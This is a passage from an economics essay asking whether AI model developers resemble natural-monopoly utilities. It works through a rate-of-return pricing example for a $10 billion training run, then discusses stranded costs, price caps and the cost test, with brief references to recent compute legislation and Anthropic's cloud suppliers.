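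Some official proposals in 2025 borrowed from this programme. That September, California passed a law setting up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster. In Congress, the CREATE AI Act would establish a national computing resource for researchers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up options for government oversight, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. None of the three would require a lab to serve everyone or let a regulator set its prices.

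### What a regulated price would look like

Suppose a regulator applied the rate-of-return formula, with an allowed return of 7 per cent, to a lab that spends $10 billion training a model, then $2 billion a year running it, and sells 2,000 trillion tokens a year. The first year's price would depend almost entirely on how long the regulator expects the model to last.

| | Written off over 30 years | Written off over one year |
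|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $2.00bn | $2.00bn |
| Depreciation | $0.33bn | $10.00bn |
| Return of 7% | $0.70bn | $0.70bn |
| Allowed revenue | $3.03bn | $12.70bn |
| Price per million tokens | $1.52 | $6.35 |

The 30-year price starts lower than the one-year price, but the lab needs a new model every year. If it spends another $10 billion each year and sells the same number of tokens, the one-year price stays at $6.35, while the 30-year price rises every year as customers pay for more old models. The 30-year price passes $6.35 in the twelfth year and reaches $11.43 in the thirtieth. By then the capital base is $155 billion, nearly all of it the cost of models that customers no longer use.

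A competitor that entered in the thirtieth year would have no old models to pay for and could charge $6.35. The regulated lab would lose its customers and never recover the rest of its spending, unless the government kept competitors out. American power companies faced this problem in the 1990s, when several states opened generation to competition and some older power stations could no longer earn back their cost. Regulators often let the companies recover these "stranded costs" through an extra charge on customers' bills, but a lab would have new stranded costs every year.

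A one-year write-off fits the short life of a model, but it leaves the regulator little influence over the price through the return it allows. If investors wanted a 30 per cent return because a new model might fail, the price would rise only from $6.35 to $7.50. Most of the price comes from the $10 billion training cost, so the regulator would have to judge whether the training run was worth that much, usually before anyone knew how good the model would be. In 1906 Chicago's engineers could not check Insull's figures even for cables and generators that already existed.

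British regulators have often capped utilities' prices directly, which gives a company a reason to cut its costs. A cap on a particular model would do little, because labs seldom raise the price of a model already on sale. A cap on all of a lab's models would need a measure of quality, and published price indexes differ on how fast the price of a given quality is falling.

### Which conditions of natural monopoly the market meets

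The market meets the basic cost test at any one moment. On the figures above, one lab could train a model and serve every customer for $12 billion. Two labs that each trained an equally good model would together spend $22 billion to serve the same customers. If the second lab waited six months and trained its model for $2 billion, the total would be $14 billion, still more than one lab would spend.

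The test assumes that both labs make the same thing. In fact they compete to make better models, which benefits customers, so much of the second lab's $10 billion is not wasted. The test also does not show whether a monopoly would last. Insull's monopoly lasted because a competitor would have had to lay its own cables under the same streets. A competing lab can reach the same customers over the internet, and the leader's model will lose most of its value within a year.

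Claude's position on classified networks before 2026 was the closest any lab came to a utility's protected territory. That position depended on security approvals, and the Pentagon ended it by approving other suppliers. The monopoly argument fits cloud and chip companies better than model developers, because their investments last longer and cost more to copy. Even so, Anthropic has several cloud suppliers, renting from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX at the same time.
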